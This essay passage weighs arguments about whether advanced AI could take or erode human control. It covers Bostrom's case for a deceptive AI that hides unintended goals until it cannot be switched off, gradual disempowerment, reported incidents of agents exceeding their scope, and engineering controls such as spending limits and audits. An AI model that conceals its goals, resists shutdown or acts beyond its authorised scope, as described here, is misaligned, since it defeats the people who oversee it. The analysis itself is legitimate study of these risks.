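A steam engine couldn't rule anyone because it couldn't choose what to do. The closest thing it had to a goal was the speed maintained by its governor, a pair of spinning balls that Watt fitted to his engines in 1788. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. If an engineer shut off the steam, the engine stopped, because it had no other way to reach its set speed.

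An AI agent can look for another way to reach its goal when a step fails. Developers train an agent until it behaves well in tests, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may have learned to pursue something slightly different from what they intended. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses some of them. These incidents are evidence that agents can go beyond their instructions, but not that they could keep power once people tried to stop them.

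Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the classic argument for how an AI system could gain that much power. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and harder if someone switches the system off. A capable system with unintended goals would therefore have reasons to gather resources, and to behave well until nobody could stop it. If it could also improve itself much faster than rivals could catch up, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines, as quoted by Forethought, as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". States and companies could also hold such an advantage.

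The argument holds only if a system has stable long-term goals, people fail to detect those goals, and the system has a large lead over every rival system. Growth matters to the third condition because a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could produce such a lead. But if several companies stay within a few months of each other, any one system would face others of similar ability, some of them working for people who wanted to stop it.

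A country or AI system that gains an advantage also might not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and by far the largest economy, and it didn't try to take over the world. Bostrom replies that an AI system might lack whatever held the Americans back, such as scruples, fear of failure or disagreement among themselves. That is possible, but it depends on the motives of systems nobody has built.

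### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over their societies even if no AI system ever plotted to seize it. The paper starts from the fact that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers. American households do about 70% of the country's spending, mostly with money earned by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

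If machines did people's work better, firms and governments would need people less. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded by oil, which often depend little on their people and answer to them less. Such a government could also use AI for policing and war, and AI would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers might.

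The obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but the state would gain power over them just as they lost their influence on it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich for a long time while their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities.

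When a machine replaces a worker, the worker's wage goes to the machine's owner, which is still a person or a company that people own. That leads to a very unequal society, or a powerful state, rather than rule by AI. For AI to take control, the owners must also hand over their decisions, and this step in the argument needs more support than the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect owners to do this because AI would act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise it, and because cautious owners would lose to less cautious ones. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, but they can dismiss the managers. An owner who understood nothing of the business might find that hard.

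People who no longer work don't always lose their influence, either. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on everyone else's work, and that Norway is an exception among many oil states that ended up undemocratic. Still, both cases suggest that votes and laws can partly replace economic usefulness as a source of influence.

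Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. He writes that its feedback loops all make things worse, as if people would watch themselves lose power without organising, striking or voting against it. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before it arrives. The local opposition that has already stopped American data centre projects fits his view. His argument makes a smooth loss of power look much less likely, but he doesn't offer it as reassurance, because a violent reaction could be as bad as the decline it prevented.

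History partly supports Jedlička. Industrialisation produced trade unions, factory laws and eventually welfare states. But the London dockers who went on strike in 1889 won partly because ships sat in the port unloaded. If machines had been unloading them, the employers could have waited. The best historical examples of successful resistance come from times when workers could stop production, a power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest for the early years, while most people still have jobs they can refuse to do.

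### Who decides what AI may do

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control throughout. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. However capable a system is, it can only move money or open valves if someone connects it to a bank account or a control panel. They accept that systems will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, and want to limit how much power people give them.

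Narayanan and Kapoor have many methods in mind for controlling AI, most of them from ordinary engineering. A company can let a bookkeeping agent read its accounts but not make payments. Another program can halt the agent when spending passes a limit, and auditors can check a sample of its work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that keeping control of AI doesn't look particularly hard and doesn't require AI to share human values.

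Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to hand over decisions slowly, because a system must prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. This works well against a system that takes instructions too literally, since it would fail early and visibly, but less well against one that behaves until it has power. They call such deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's inner workings and use other AI to catch it. They consider catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero.

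Narayanan and Kapoor disagree directly with Kulveit and colleagues about competition. They use self-driving cars as evidence that carelessness puts a company at a disadvantage. Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But they admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would be much more like social media than like a car crash, because there would be no single event to investigate.

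They also concede that if a person had to approve every action an AI system took, either that person would start approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. Their alternatives, such as audits and spending limits, are cheaper, and competing firms should be more likely to keep them. It is an open question whether these measures would still work on a system that does the work of a whole company.

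The essay's biggest omission is military AI, which it deliberately leaves out on the grounds that the subject involves classified abilities and needs a deeper analysis. But armies face rivals who may not wait for a system to be proven before using it, and no regulator can revoke another country's licence. Military force is also how an industrial lead has most directly become power over others, as in the Opium War.

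### Growth without dominance

Even growth far faster than in the industrial revolution wouldn't have to produce any of these outcomes. If every country grew by 10% a year for 30 years, world output would rise about 17-fold, more than output per person rose in the whole of the 20th century, but no country's share would change. AI wouldn't even have to become the main means of production, measured by income. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those people could earn most of the income, as in the bottleneck models. And if machines did all the work, their owners or the voters could still be in charge, provided they had kept the means to enforce their decisions.

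Dominance can also come without much growth. The navy that defeated China was a small part of the British economy, and the world today spends only about 2.5% of its output on armed forces. A country could gain a decisive lead in autonomous weapons while its economy grew at 2% a year. A government could replace its soldiers and police with machines, and no longer need anyone's willingness to obey, in a decade when productivity hardly grew.
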